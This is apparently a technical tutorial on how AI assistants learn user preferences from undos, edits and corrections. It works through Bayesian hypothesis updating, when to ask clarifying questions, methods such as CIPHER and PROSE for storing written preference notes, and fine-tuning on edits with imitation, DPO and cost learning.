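The timing of a correction also helped identify where the person wanted the shape to go, but only early on. Once the person had released the arm, its position was enough to identify the target, and timing added nothing. An email assistant usually sees the completed correction, so timing is likely to matter most for interruptions, where the user stops the work without showing what they wanted.

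### One undo, three explanations

Suppose the assistant is considering three explanations for the restored review. The numbers are invented.

- Never decline: the user wants to answer every invitation personally. Prior 0.2.
- This sender: the user wants to keep this organiser's meetings. Prior 0.3.
- This week only: the user needs this one review, for a reason that will have passed by next week. Prior 0.5.

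The undo is equally likely under all three explanations, say with probability 0.9. Multiplying each prior by 0.9 and rescaling to add up to 1 gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 again. The undo is evidence that the user isn't happy for the assistant to decline whatever clashes, but it doesn't help to choose among the three explanations. If the assistant now stores the note "keep this sender's meetings", it is relying on the prior and not on anything the user did.

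The assistant then declines an invitation from a different sender, and the user lets it stand. Assume for now that the user sees every action. Under "never decline" they would undo this one with probability 0.9, so the chance of their leaving it alone is 0.1. Under the other two explanations they would undo it with probability 0.05, which allows for slips and unrelated reasons, so the chance of their leaving it alone is 0.95. (The noisy-choice formula with β = 1 gives these figures if restoring the meeting is worth about 2.2 points more than leaving it declined in the first case and 2.9 points less in the others.) Multiplying priors by probabilities gives

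never decline: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020

this sender: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285

this week only: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

The products sum to 0.78, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of about 0.03, 0.37 and 0.61. The user saw that one invitation had been declined and let the refusal stand, which almost rules out "never decline".

Now suppose the user notices only 30% of the assistant's actions. The chance of an undo under "never decline" falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the chance of silence rises to 0.73. Under the other explanations, the chance of silence is 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.985.

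| Explanation | Prior | After the undo | After silence, if the user sees everything | After silence, if the user notices 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| This sender | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| This week only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

If the user has a 30% chance of noticing each declined invitation, it takes seven or eight silences to make "never decline" as unlikely as one silence would from a user who certainly looked. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the chances of noticing are independent. A user who never opens the list of declined invitations will miss all eight, and their silence will wrongly make the assistant more confident that it may decline invitations.

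The ratio between "this sender" and "this week only" stays at three to five no matter how long the user stays silent about other people's meetings, because both explanations make the same prediction about a different sender. To separate them, the assistant needs another invitation from the original organiser in a later week. If it leaves that invitation in place and the user declines it, "this week only" becomes more likely.

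A developer should do this arithmetic in ordinary code. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' stated beliefs with exact Bayesian calculations. It found that the models did not update accurately without a reasoning step, and that their beliefs drifted far from the correct ones after only a few observations. A language model is better used to propose explanations and judge how well each one fits the user's behaviour. Those judgements may also be poor, but a developer can inspect them one by one.

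### When the true reason is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed explanations, even if every one of them is wrong. Suppose that the user leads a project and wants to keep any meeting about it, whoever sends the invitation. The restored review was about this project. The assistant declines a second sender's meeting about the project, and the user restores that too. The three explanations had probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 before this undo. The probability of "never decline" now rises to 0.82, although it is false, because the undo had only a 0.05 chance under each of the other two. The assistant then declines a third sender's meeting on another subject, and the user sees this and accepts it. The probabilities become 0.32, 0.25 and 0.42, which makes "this week only" the most probable, although no explanation on the list accounts for all three events.

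A simple safeguard is to add "none of these" to the list. Suppose the assistant adds it just after the first undo with a probability of 0.1, scaling the others down to make room. The new entry predicts every later undo or silence with probability 0.5, as if the user were choosing at random. After the same two events, "none of these" has a probability of 0.33, ahead of "this week only" at 0.28, "never decline" at 0.21 and "this sender" at 0.17. The assistant still doesn't know about the project, but it has reason not to store a lesson yet.

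*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) built a more general form of this safeguard into a robot arm. Earlier methods fixed β in advance, but this robot estimates it along with the weights θ, which represent how much the person cares about features such as the cup's height above the table. The estimate of β is high when some set of weights explains a push well and low when none does. When the estimate is low, the robot treats the push as little more than noise and barely changes the weights.

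The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm, so the robot uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the features in the robot's model by the same amount. ‖u‖² and ‖u*‖² are the squared sizes of the two pushes, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind the effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone who wants to tilt the cup upright may also lower it a little by accident. If height is the only feature in the model, most of that push does nothing to change it, so u* is much smaller than u and β̂ is low.

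The robot then estimates p, the probability that its known features explain the push, using earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew. The weights change by

θ(new) = θ(old) − p · α · (Φ(H) − Φ(R)),

which is the rule of Bajcsy and colleagues from 2017 with the step multiplied by p. The minus sign is there because these weights measure costs: a push that lowers the cup's path raises the weight on height, and the robot then plans lower paths. When p is 1, the robot learns as before. When p is 0, it keeps its old weights.

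Twelve people tested both rules on four household tasks. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Participants saw the desired movement beforehand, so everyone was correcting towards the same goal. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's actual movement were from those of the desired one.

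Where the robot lacked the relevant feature, this error was significantly smaller with the new rule (p = 0.001). Where it had the feature, the two rules did about equally well, so the extra caution did no measurable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule, such as the robot changing parts of the task that were already correct. They did not find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, as one would expect from a rule that only prevents it from learning the wrong thing.

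The method can still fail to detect that the robot lacks a relevant feature. In an earlier test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to move a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, and it inferred with high confidence that people cared about the laptop. In the running example, the assistant would make the same mistake if it learned "keep this sender's meetings" because one colleague happens to organise most of the project's reviews.

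Bobu and colleagues add that the problem gets worse as the range of hypotheses grows, because some hypothesis will then fit almost any single correction. This is a serious difficulty for assistants built on language models, which can produce a plausible reason for any correction. They suggest using more varied evidence, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit many different corrections. A low β̂ can also mean that the person doesn't choose as the formula assumes, and the method cannot distinguish this from a missing hypothesis. They propose that a robot working with a person stop and ask when no hypothesis fits.

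### When to ask

Asking is worthwhile when the answer would improve what the assistant does by more than the question costs. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) calls this the value-of-information account of asking and connects it with Horvitz's principles for mixed-initiative software. In terms of costs,

value of an answer = expected cost of the best action now − expected cost of the best action once the answer is known.

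The following week, the same organiser invites the user to another review, which again clashes with something. For a user who notices 30% of actions, "never decline" and "this sender" have a combined posterior probability of 0.47, and both imply that the user wants to keep the review. The probability that the user would be content for the assistant to decline it is 0.53.

Suppose that wrongly declining costs the user 10 minutes of apologies and rearranging, and wrongly keeping the invitation costs 2 minutes, because the user has to deal with the clash. The expected costs are

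decline: 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 minutes

keep: 0.53 × 2 ≈ 1.1 minutes

Without an answer, the assistant should keep the invitation, with an expected loss of 1.1 minutes. A reliable answer would save those 1.1 minutes, so the assistant should ask if reading and answering the question takes half a minute.

Whether the assistant should ask depends heavily on how much time a mistake would waste. If wrongly keeping the invitation wastes only 30 seconds, the user's answer would save about 16 seconds on average, and the assistant should keep the invitation without asking, even though it is just as uncertain as before. The reliability of the answer also matters. With the original time losses, if the user's reply reflects what they want only nine times in ten, the average saving drops from 1.1 minutes to just under half a minute, and the question is no longer quite worth asking.

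*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that automates this comparison. A language model proposes several interpretations of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's possible answers to a question and estimates how much better the resulting action would be. It asks only if the value of asking, minus the burden of the question and the answer, is higher than the value of acting at once.

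The value of acting includes what the assistant would learn if the user corrected it afterwards. When a mistake is easy to correct, the assistant can act first and learn from a correction what it would have learned by asking. In tests on ambiguous factual questions, most systems asked more when simulated users could also correct their answers, while REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Acting first makes sense for a draft reply, which the user will read before it goes out, but not for declining an invitation, because the organiser sees that immediately.

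On a set of simulated cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a system that always asked, by about six percentage points, so asking more questions does not guarantee a better result. Language models simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR also evaluates only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose benefit appears several steps later.

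Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared REVOIR with a version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. On the factual questions, that version was nearly as accurate but asked considerably more questions. Reducing uncertainty is the wrong target because an answer can tell the assistant a good deal about the user without changing its next action, as might happen with "Do you like the organiser?"

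Developers cannot rely on a language model to strike this balance unaided. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models asked too few questions, and even fewer when given more reasoning effort. The models in *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) asked too many. In a small test workspace, they asked a question on 82–93% of requests that were already clear, such as which draft to send to Sam when only one was addressed to him. The two results come from different models and tasks, and together they suggest that a model's default willingness to ask is a poor guide to whether a question is needed.

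It helps to tell the model how valuable the user's time is. *LHAW* (2026) gave a model one of three descriptions of its user: someone ready to answer, someone busy but available, or an executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The more valuable the user's time, the more each question improved the result. Similarly, under OpenAI's written rules for its models, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of a question, and should usually attempt the task and state any assumption the user might want to correct. The exceptions include cases where a mistake would do too much harm, for instance because it is hard to reverse.

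The assistant can often find out why the user intervened without asking them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. In that setting, each time a search finds the missing information, the person is free to help with something else. After an undo, the assistant should check whether the clashing meeting still exists before it asks the user. If it still needs to ask, it can work on other tasks while it waits.

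The question should also separate explanations that lead to different actions. If the assistant asks "Why did you restore this?", the user has to write an explanation, and the assistant may not learn from the reply what to do next time. "Keep all of this organiser's reviews, or just this one?" takes one click to answer and shows whether the choice applies beyond this week. It needs a third option, "something else", so that a user who restored the review because they care about the project doesn't have to pick a wrong answer. Asking straight after the undo means the user still remembers the reason, while waiting for the organiser's next invitation avoids a question that may never matter. It makes sense to ask at once about a weekly review, but the assistant can wait if the organiser has written only once in three years.

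## Turning edits into written preferences

Once an assistant has a plausible explanation for an edit, it can save the explanation as a written note. CIPHER, the algorithm Gao and colleagues proposed for their PRELUDE framework, does this, and later methods build on it. PRELUDE assumes that a single preference that can be put into words explains all the edits to a draft. This is often wrong for email, where a user may shorten a draft, correct a date and add news from a phone call in the same edit.

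### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a list of past situations, each with a short note. It stores a situation as a vector, a list of numbers that a small language model computes from the text so that similar texts get similar numbers. For each new email, it goes through five steps:

1. It computes the email's vector u and compares it with every stored vector v by cosine similarity, (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
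2. It takes the notes from the k most similar situations. Gao and colleagues tried k = 1 and k = 5.
3. If it has several notes, it asks the language model to merge them into one phrase, f, that keeps the preferences they most often mention.
4. It adds f to the prompt and writes the draft.
5. It measures the edit distance between the draft and the user's final version. If the distance exceeds a threshold δ, it shows the model both texts, asks what the changes reveal about the user's style, and stores the answer with the new email's vector. If the distance is δ or less, it stores f again.

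The threshold keeps CIPHER from undermining a note that works. When the user barely edits a draft, the note behind it was probably good. If CIPHER prompted the model to explain the difference between two nearly identical texts, the output would be that the user has no particular preference. CIPHER would then store that output for the same kind of email where the old note had just worked.

Suppose δ is 10 tokens and the store is empty. A client emails to ask for a meeting, and the assistant drafts its courteous four-paragraph reply. The user cuts this to two sentences, a change of 130 tokens. The assistant asks the model to explain the edit, gets "brief and direct, no pleasantries", and stores that with the vector of the client's email.

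The next day a second client writes to move a meeting. The first client's email is the closest and only match, so the assistant adds the note stored with it to the prompt and drafts two sentences offering Tuesday. The user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and sends the reply. The edit distance is 1, so the assistant keeps the old note and stores it a second time, with the second client's email.

CIPHER kept the note about length but did not record the change of day. It is designed to learn style, so a developer needs another way to learn from small factual corrections. The store also now holds the same note twice, and after fifty such emails it could hold fifty copies. If a user then deletes one copy, the assistant will still apply the preference from the others.

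### Results with a simulated user

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, with 200 documents for each. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the document's source, which the assistant was not told. For example, summaries of Wikipedia pages had to be brief bullet points, and summaries of news articles had to suit young children. An email about a personal problem had to be informal and short, while a progress report to a superior needed structure and a professional greeting. The simulated user first judged whether a draft met its preferences and edited it only if it did not, because GPT-4 otherwise rewrote drafts that were already suitable.

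The table gives the total edit distance in tokens, averaged over three runs. "Examples" are past drafts with the user's edits.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One note, written after the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One note, rewritten each round from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
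| Five similar examples, with the preference stated before writing | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER, one note | 33,926 | 10,781 |
| CIPHER, five notes merged | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

These figures use one of two models for computing the vectors. CIPHER did somewhat worse on summaries with the other model but had its best email result, 8,391. The best versions reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. The simulated user changed about 156 tokens per email when the assistant learned nothing, 50 when it used five merged notes and 9 when it knew the true preference.

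Using the same note in every situation was worse than using no note on summaries, probably because it pushed the model firmly towards a style that was wrong for most documents. Putting examples in the prompt helped with summaries but not with emails, where it used nearly six times as many tokens as CIPHER.

The email result is hard to interpret. On summaries, 76% of the notes that CIPHER retrieved with k = 5 came from the right kind of document. On emails only about 25% did, which is what random choice would give. The email figure may be a mistake, because one of the four email sources consists of posts about personal problems and the other three concern research papers, so even a crude comparison of topics should beat chance. If the figure is correct, CIPHER must have saved as much editing as it did without finding the right notes. It stores a note again whenever the next draft needs little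 editing, so notes that suit several kinds of email could have been copied until they made up most of the store. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The tests with people were small. Seven people compared 15 pairs of summaries and preferred CIPHER's to those from the examples method in 73% of pairs. Three others edited summaries to fit a style the researchers had assigned rather than their own taste. They changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries, compared with 98 in those written with the true preference.

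These early results come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably explain edits better. GPT-4 failed most often when explaining edits. It often missed that the user wanted short sentences, and when it merged notes, it tended to reduce specific phrases such as "second-person narrative" to "narrative".

### Checking the notes

CIPHER writes one note to explain each edit and never tests the note. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) adds two tests. The system writes a new draft from the note, compares it with the user's text and revises the note, up to three times. It then splits the note into parts, so that "brief, with emojis" becomes two notes, and asks a model to rate how strongly the user's earlier texts support each part, on a scale from −2 to 2. It drops any part that averages below 0.25 after being checked against at least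 two texts. The system did 41% better than CIPHER on PLUME, a revised version of the summary and email tasks.

The same group's next system, PROSE, allows up to five revisions. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) scores drafts on a scale where 0 is the quality of drafts written without any preference and 100 is the quality with the true one. PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER, but a version that worked like CIPHER with better-worded prompts gained about 21 of those points. Repeated revision and checking added the other 12 and used about six times as many tokens. Checking notes against earlier texts contributed less than 2 of those 12 points. A developer should therefore improve the wording of the question about the edit before building anything more elaborate.

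Neither result measures learning from edits, because in PLUME the user writes each text from scratch. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues made this change partly because an existing draft influences what the user writes. They also found that edit distance was only weakly related to how much of the true preference was available to the assistant (a correlation of −0.43), and that it varied widely between drafts written from the same preferences. CIPHER also had to learn from whole texts, although Gao and colleagues designed it for edits. In a test with 16 people, drafts from PROSE combined with examples were preferred to CIPHER's in 92% of comparisons.

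Evidence from people who did edit is less encouraging. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tried two simplified methods, one that put past edits in the prompt and one that kept a running list of preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, a single edit was enough for both to beat an assistant that learned nothing. With 30 people, putting past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement over the course of ten summaries. The running list did, but only eight people used it, and all of them seem to have just cut sentences without rephrasing anything. Gröner and Chiou suspect that the list method's longer loading times made the more careful participants drop out, and conclude that neither method provided a clear benefit.

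The study is too small to show that such notes don't work. It excluded more than half of the people who finished and left out CIPHER's retrieval of similar situations. But it shows why results from simulated users are likely to be too good. When editing for children, GPT-4o produced texts averaging 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people, and its style was more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn.

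In one failure in the study, the model correctly noted that a user had "shortened the summary significantly", but later summaries did not get shorter because the note gave no target length. "Two or three sentences" would have been a better note.

### Keeping notes up to date

An assistant that confidently follows an old note has no reason to ask whether the user's tastes have changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with an assistant that brings drinks. It learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, then learns from her correction that she prefers tea when sleepy. Later her preference changes to coffee, but the assistant brings her tea.

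They prove that learning from corrections is essential here. Suppose that a user's preferences change K times over T rounds and that nothing in the situation reveals the change. An assistant that never learns from corrections makes a number of mistakes proportional to T. One that updates its notes after the first mistake following each change makes at most about K mistakes. The proof assumes that a correction reveals the right action, which is true of "I'd like coffee now" but seldom of an edited email.

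The model also has to be good enough at writing the notes. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), 100 simulated users each worked with an assistant on 20 problems from each of five sets. Users corrected the assistant whenever it ignored a preference, and it updated its notes after each session. One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 1.03% fewer problems with notes than without. After it was trained with rewards for recording everything the user had corrected and inventing nothing, notes improved its success by 3.43%. Most of the benefit came in the first few sessions. In a separate study, 19 people found an assistant with notes more personal and proactive over three sessions, but it had trouble carrying preferences from one kind of task to another.

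TellOnce, Zhou and colleagues' system for corrections written as sentences, also checks whether the agent follows its notes. Before activating an automatic check for a rule, it generates examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and confirms that the check classifies them all correctly. In tests with simulated users and the GPT-5.6 Luna model, agents using TellOnce broke a learned preference in 35% of rounds on one set of office-style tasks, compared with 74% for the best competing memory system and nearly 100% with no memory. The rate was 50% when agents received the relevant rules as plain text, so the checks accounted for a substantial part of the gain. The checks didn't noticeably improve how well agents did the tasks themselves.

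However, an answer can follow a user's preferences without pleasing the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports about 1,000 judgements in which 87 people compared answers written with and without their stored memories. The answers were to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. They did not consistently prefer the answers that used memory, and sometimes strongly preferred those that did not. Automatic judges favoured memory much more often than the users did, which is a reason to distrust tests of note-taking that use a model as the judge.

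### Two products

Reply.io sells an AI agent that writes sales emails. According to its help page, *AI Learnings*, the agent looks for patterns in the user's edits and turns them into rules for future messages. If a user regularly removes the recipient's name from subject lines, the agent may suggest the rule "Avoid using a prospect's name in subject lines". Users can also write their own rules and choose whether each applies to outgoing emails or to replies. They can edit, switch off or delete any rule. Rules affect only the user's own account, even if the user works in a team. The page does not specify how many edits make a pattern.

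Spellbook, which helps lawyers review contracts, stores pieces of past work instead of rules. Jamal explains in *Personalize Review Suggestions* that the feature is off until the user turns it on. It then saves small fragments of the user's review choices, compares text they accepted earlier with paragraphs in a new contract, and offers the matches as suggestions. Spellbook keeps each fragment for a year and does not use it to train models for other customers. Turning the feature off stops it from storing anything new, and users can delete saved fragments in the same settings.

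Reply.io users can see the general lesson the agent drew and object to it. Spellbook doesn't draw general lessons, which avoids wrong ones but leaves it unable to apply a user's choice to a clause that looks different. Neither help page includes data on whether users edit less afterwards.

### What to write in a rule

A phrase such as "brief and direct" is too little to store. A fuller record for the running example might look like this:

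| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Write no more than three sentences |
| Scope | Replies to clients about meeting times |
| Exceptions | The client has asked for details |
| Origin | The assistant inferred it; the user has not confirmed it |
| Evidence | Edits on 3, 9 and 17 March, with both versions of each |
| Status | Active since 17 March; last unedited draft on 2 April |
| Replaces | "Keep replies short" |

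CIPHER stores a note after one large edit, while Reply.io waits for a pattern. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how many edits are enough. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.3 that the user wants short replies to clients in general. A user who does will shorten a long draft with probability 0.8, and one who doesn't will still shorten it with probability 0.2, for reasons specific to that email. The probability of a lasting preference is then 0.63 after one such edit, 0.87 after two and 0.96 after three. Two or three edits are therefore a sensible minimum for matters of style, provided they come from different conversations. One is enough if the user states the rule in words, and the assistant can ask a new user to confirm it.

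CIPHER leaves the scope of a note implicit. The note applies wherever the vectors are similar, and the user can't see where that will be. A written scope is easier to inspect. It is safer to limit the scope at first to the kinds of email in which the edits occurred, and widen it only when further edits support doing so.

When two rules conflict, the assistant should usually follow the narrower one, so "full details for the law firm" overrides "three sentences for clients". If both have the same scope, it should follow the newer one, unless the user wrote the older rule and the assistant only inferred the newer one. The user's current instruction overrides any stored rule, as it does in TellOnce.

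It is better to remove conflicts when a rule is written than to leave the model to resolve them during a task. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) describes how the memory system Mem0 compares each new item with its existing entries, then adds the item, updates or deletes an old entry, or does nothing. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a user who had asked for 60-minute study sessions switches to 120 minutes, and the agent updates the existing entry instead of adding a second one. *HabitusMem* (2026) also records how credible each preference is, where it applies and whether the user has changed or withdrawn it.

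Spellbook's one-year limit is easy to explain to users, but age is a poor guide to whether a rule still holds. A preference about the annual report, for example, may not be needed again for a year. TellOnce removes a rule only when the user explicitly retracts it, which is safe for stated rules but would keep a mistaken inference indefinitely. For inferred rules, it makes more sense to record when the rule last produced a draft that the user read and left unchanged, and to suspend the rule after two or three edits that contradict it.

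The links to the supporting edits are useful when a rule has to be removed. If it turns out that the user shortened all three replies while travelling, the assistant can withdraw the rule. If the user deletes the rule, the assistant must also mark those edits as used, or it will infer the same rule from them the next night.

### Where written notes fall short

Written notes about a user's preferences leave the model unchanged, and the user can correct them. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* analyses fine-tuning on edits, which leaves the user no written preference to find and delete.

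Users need a delete button that acts directly on the stored notes, as both products have, so they don't have to rely on asking the assistant to forget. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests agents that save users' questionable claims in their notes and then rely on them in later tasks. One agent failed 36.3% of later tasks in the same field when nobody corrected it. Taking the claim back in conversation reduced this only to 33.6%, while correcting the stored notes reduced it to 30.3%. Even after two rounds of such corrections, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

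Drafts written from the user's past texts matched the true preferences better than drafts written from PROSE's notes, scoring 1.37 and 1.07 respectively on a scale from −2 to 2, averaged over four models. The past texts were better at conveying form, such as that of a forum post, while the notes were better at conveying tone, such as "sharply critical". Drafts written from both scored 1.49. Storing one or two of the user's own emails with each rule is therefore worthwhile, although it adds tokens to every prompt and keeps more of other people's correspondence.

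An assistant can avoid some of the risk of retrieving the wrong note. An email assistant can use the recipient, who is often a better guide to the right style than the topic of the message. When a user has only a few dozen rules, the assistant may be able to skip retrieval and put them all in the prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' main tests, selecting only the relevant rules reduced violations by just 1 to 5 percentage points compared with including the whole list.

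## Fine-tuning a model on user edits

An assistant can also learn from edits through fine-tuning, using the same records it needs for its notes: the situation x, the draft y and the user's final version y′. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compares three ways of using each record. The model can learn to imitate the final version, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing.

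Suppose a client asks for a meeting. The assistant writes "I would be delighted to meet on Tuesday", and the user changes this to "Happy to meet on Tuesday". The edit distance is four words. Dividing this by the eight words of the draft, as in the paper's experiments, gives an edit cost of 0.5.

### Three objectives

Imitation trains the policy π to give the user's version a high probability. For each record, training tries to make this number as large as possible:

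log π(y′ | x),

where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes y′ in situation x. If the model gives "Happy to meet on Tuesday" a probability of 0.001, the logarithm is −6.9, and raising the probability to 0.01 brings it to −4.6. The draft y doesn't appear in the formula, so it makes no difference whether the user changed one word or all of them.

Preference learning uses both versions. The paper applies a common method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which maximises

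log σ(β · log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]).

Here π_ref is the model before training, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The developer sets β, and a larger value keeps the trained model closer to the original. Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of "Happy to meet on Tuesday" and halves that of the draft, σ rises to 0.8 with β = 1. The objective depends only on the size of one ratio relative to the other, so it also improves when both versions become less likely, as long as the draft's probability falls by a larger factor.

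Cost learning uses the draft and the size of the edit, but not the words the user chose. It first fits a cost model f, which predicts how much the user would edit a given draft, by minimising

(f(x, y) − c)², with c = Δ(y, y′).

For the client's email, f should learn to predict 0.5 for the draft. In the second step, reinforcement learning has the model write new drafts and minimises the average of

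f(x, y) + β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

The second term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Unlike the other two methods, this one can score drafts that no user has seen, such as "Tuesday works".

### When each objective fails

Training a model to imitate edited drafts goes wrong when users only partly fix them. A user who wants two sentences may cut four paragraphs to two and send the result. The model then learns to write two paragraphs, and more such edits make it do so more consistently.

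The paper puts a limit on this error. Let D be the distance between the original model and the ideal policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γ be the smallest chance that a user turns a draft straight into the best reply. With unlimited data, imitation is guaranteed to reduce the distance to (1 − γ) · D or less. If D is 0.9 and γ is 0.2, the limit is 0.72. To get a better guarantee, the developer has to deploy the new model, collect edits of its drafts and train again. In this example, each round multiplies the limit by 0.8, so after ten rounds it is about 0.1.

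Preference learning works better with incomplete edits, because two paragraphs are still better than four for this user. However, the usual analysis of DPO assumes that the model wrote both texts independently, and here the user made one by editing the other. The two texts share most of their words, and the user's version may contain phrases the model would almost never write. Such pairs carry little information about replies that resemble neither text, so the data doesn't prevent the model from getting worse when it writes those replies. This may partly explain why the DPO models in the paper's experiments tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers had to trim the repetition automatically.

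Cost learning fails when the cost model is wrong about unfamiliar drafts. The records contain only the old model's drafts. If those drafts were all long, and the shorter ones needed less editing, the cost model may predict almost no editing for a one-word reply. Reinforcement learning will then push the assistant towards one-word replies. The paper's remedy is to use the highest cost predicted by any cost model that fits the records well, which raises the predicted cost of unfamiliar drafts. This maximum is impractical to compute for a real assistant. The researchers used it in their proofs but did not test cost learning in their experiments.

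None of the three methods can identify an edit that the assistant could not have anticipated. If the user adds "Anna will join by phone" after a call, imitation and preference learning both make the model more likely to invent a similar detail, and cost learning penalises a draft that was as good as it could have been. A developer should use the logged context to find such records and remove them before training.

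### The balance equation

The paper's results for imitation and preference learning rest on an assumption about how people edit, which it calls the balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x).

The left side compares the probability that a user edits y into y′ with the probability that a user edits y′ into y. On the right, π* is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy writes two-paragraph replies three times as often as four-paragraph ones, then users must be three times as likely to cut four paragraphs to two as to expand two into four. The paper also assumes that a user has some chance of turning any draft into the best reply in a single edit.

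With the balance equation, an edit becomes a noisy choice between two texts. Given two versions of a reply, the probability that y′ is the edited one is

σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′)) / β),

where c(x, y) is the average cost of editing y. This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with low cost in place of high reward and 1/β as the user's reliability. DPO needs preferences of this form, so the equation justifies using it on edits even though the model wrote only one text in each pair.

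A hurried user might prefer two sentences but accept anything up to two paragraphs. This user always cuts four paragraphs to two and leaves shorter replies alone. The equation fails here because the user never expands two paragraphs into four, so the left side has a zero in the denominator, while the right side is an ordinary number such as three. This does limited harm to preference learning, since the pair still ranks the two texts correctly and only exaggerates how strong the preference is.

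The definition of the ideal policy is a bigger problem. The paper derives it from edit costs:

π*(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(−c(x, y) / β).

The hurried user edits neither a two-paragraph draft nor a two-sentence one, so both count as needing no edits. If the original model writes two paragraphs five times as often as two sentences, the "ideal" policy does too. The theory therefore aims for drafts the user will put up with, which may not be the ones they would like best. More edits from the same user would not change this. To learn which draft the user prefers, the assistant would have to ask, or occasionally offer two versions and see which one the user sends.

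The paper describes a user who meets its assumptions. This user ignores the draft when choosing the final reply, is more likely to choose the best reply than any other, and puts the same effort into every change. The example proves that the assumptions can all hold at once, but it isn't evidence that people edit this way.

### Choosing between trained models

Since the objectives fail for different users, the paper combines them in two ways. The first adds the imitation objective, multiplied by a weight λ, to the preference objective and trains one model on the sum. The second trains several models separately and lets a bandit algorithm decide which of them writes each new draft. A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value, and has to balance using the one that has done best so far against trying the others. Here it picks the model with the lowest value of

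C / N − α · √(ln t / N),

where C is the total edit cost of the model's drafts so far, N is the number of drafts it has written, t is the number of the current round, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term is large for a model that has written few drafts, which gives it another chance.

Suppose α is 0.5 and there are three models: one trained by imitation, one by preference learning and one on the combined objective. Each writes one email in the first three rounds, and the edit costs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. The next rounds, with invented edit costs, go as follows:

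| Round | Imitation | Preference | Combined | Model used | Edit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.09 | −0.29 | −0.19 | Preference | 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −0.23 | Combined | 0.1 |
| 6 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.22 | Combined | 0.4 |
| 7 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.10 | Imitation | not yet known |

In round 4 the preference model has the lowest average cost and writes the next email. The user changes a lot of it, perhaps only to add some news, and the model's average rises to 0.45. The combined model writes the emails in rounds 5 and 6. In round 7 the algorithm returns to the imitation model, because the one draft that model has written is weak evidence against it, even though it needed a lot of editing.

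This kind of choice needs far fewer edits than training a model. However, the exploration requires extra editing from the user, who may also notice that the assistant's style changes from one email to the next. If one model is better than the others for everyone, the developer should just use that model.

### Results with simulated users

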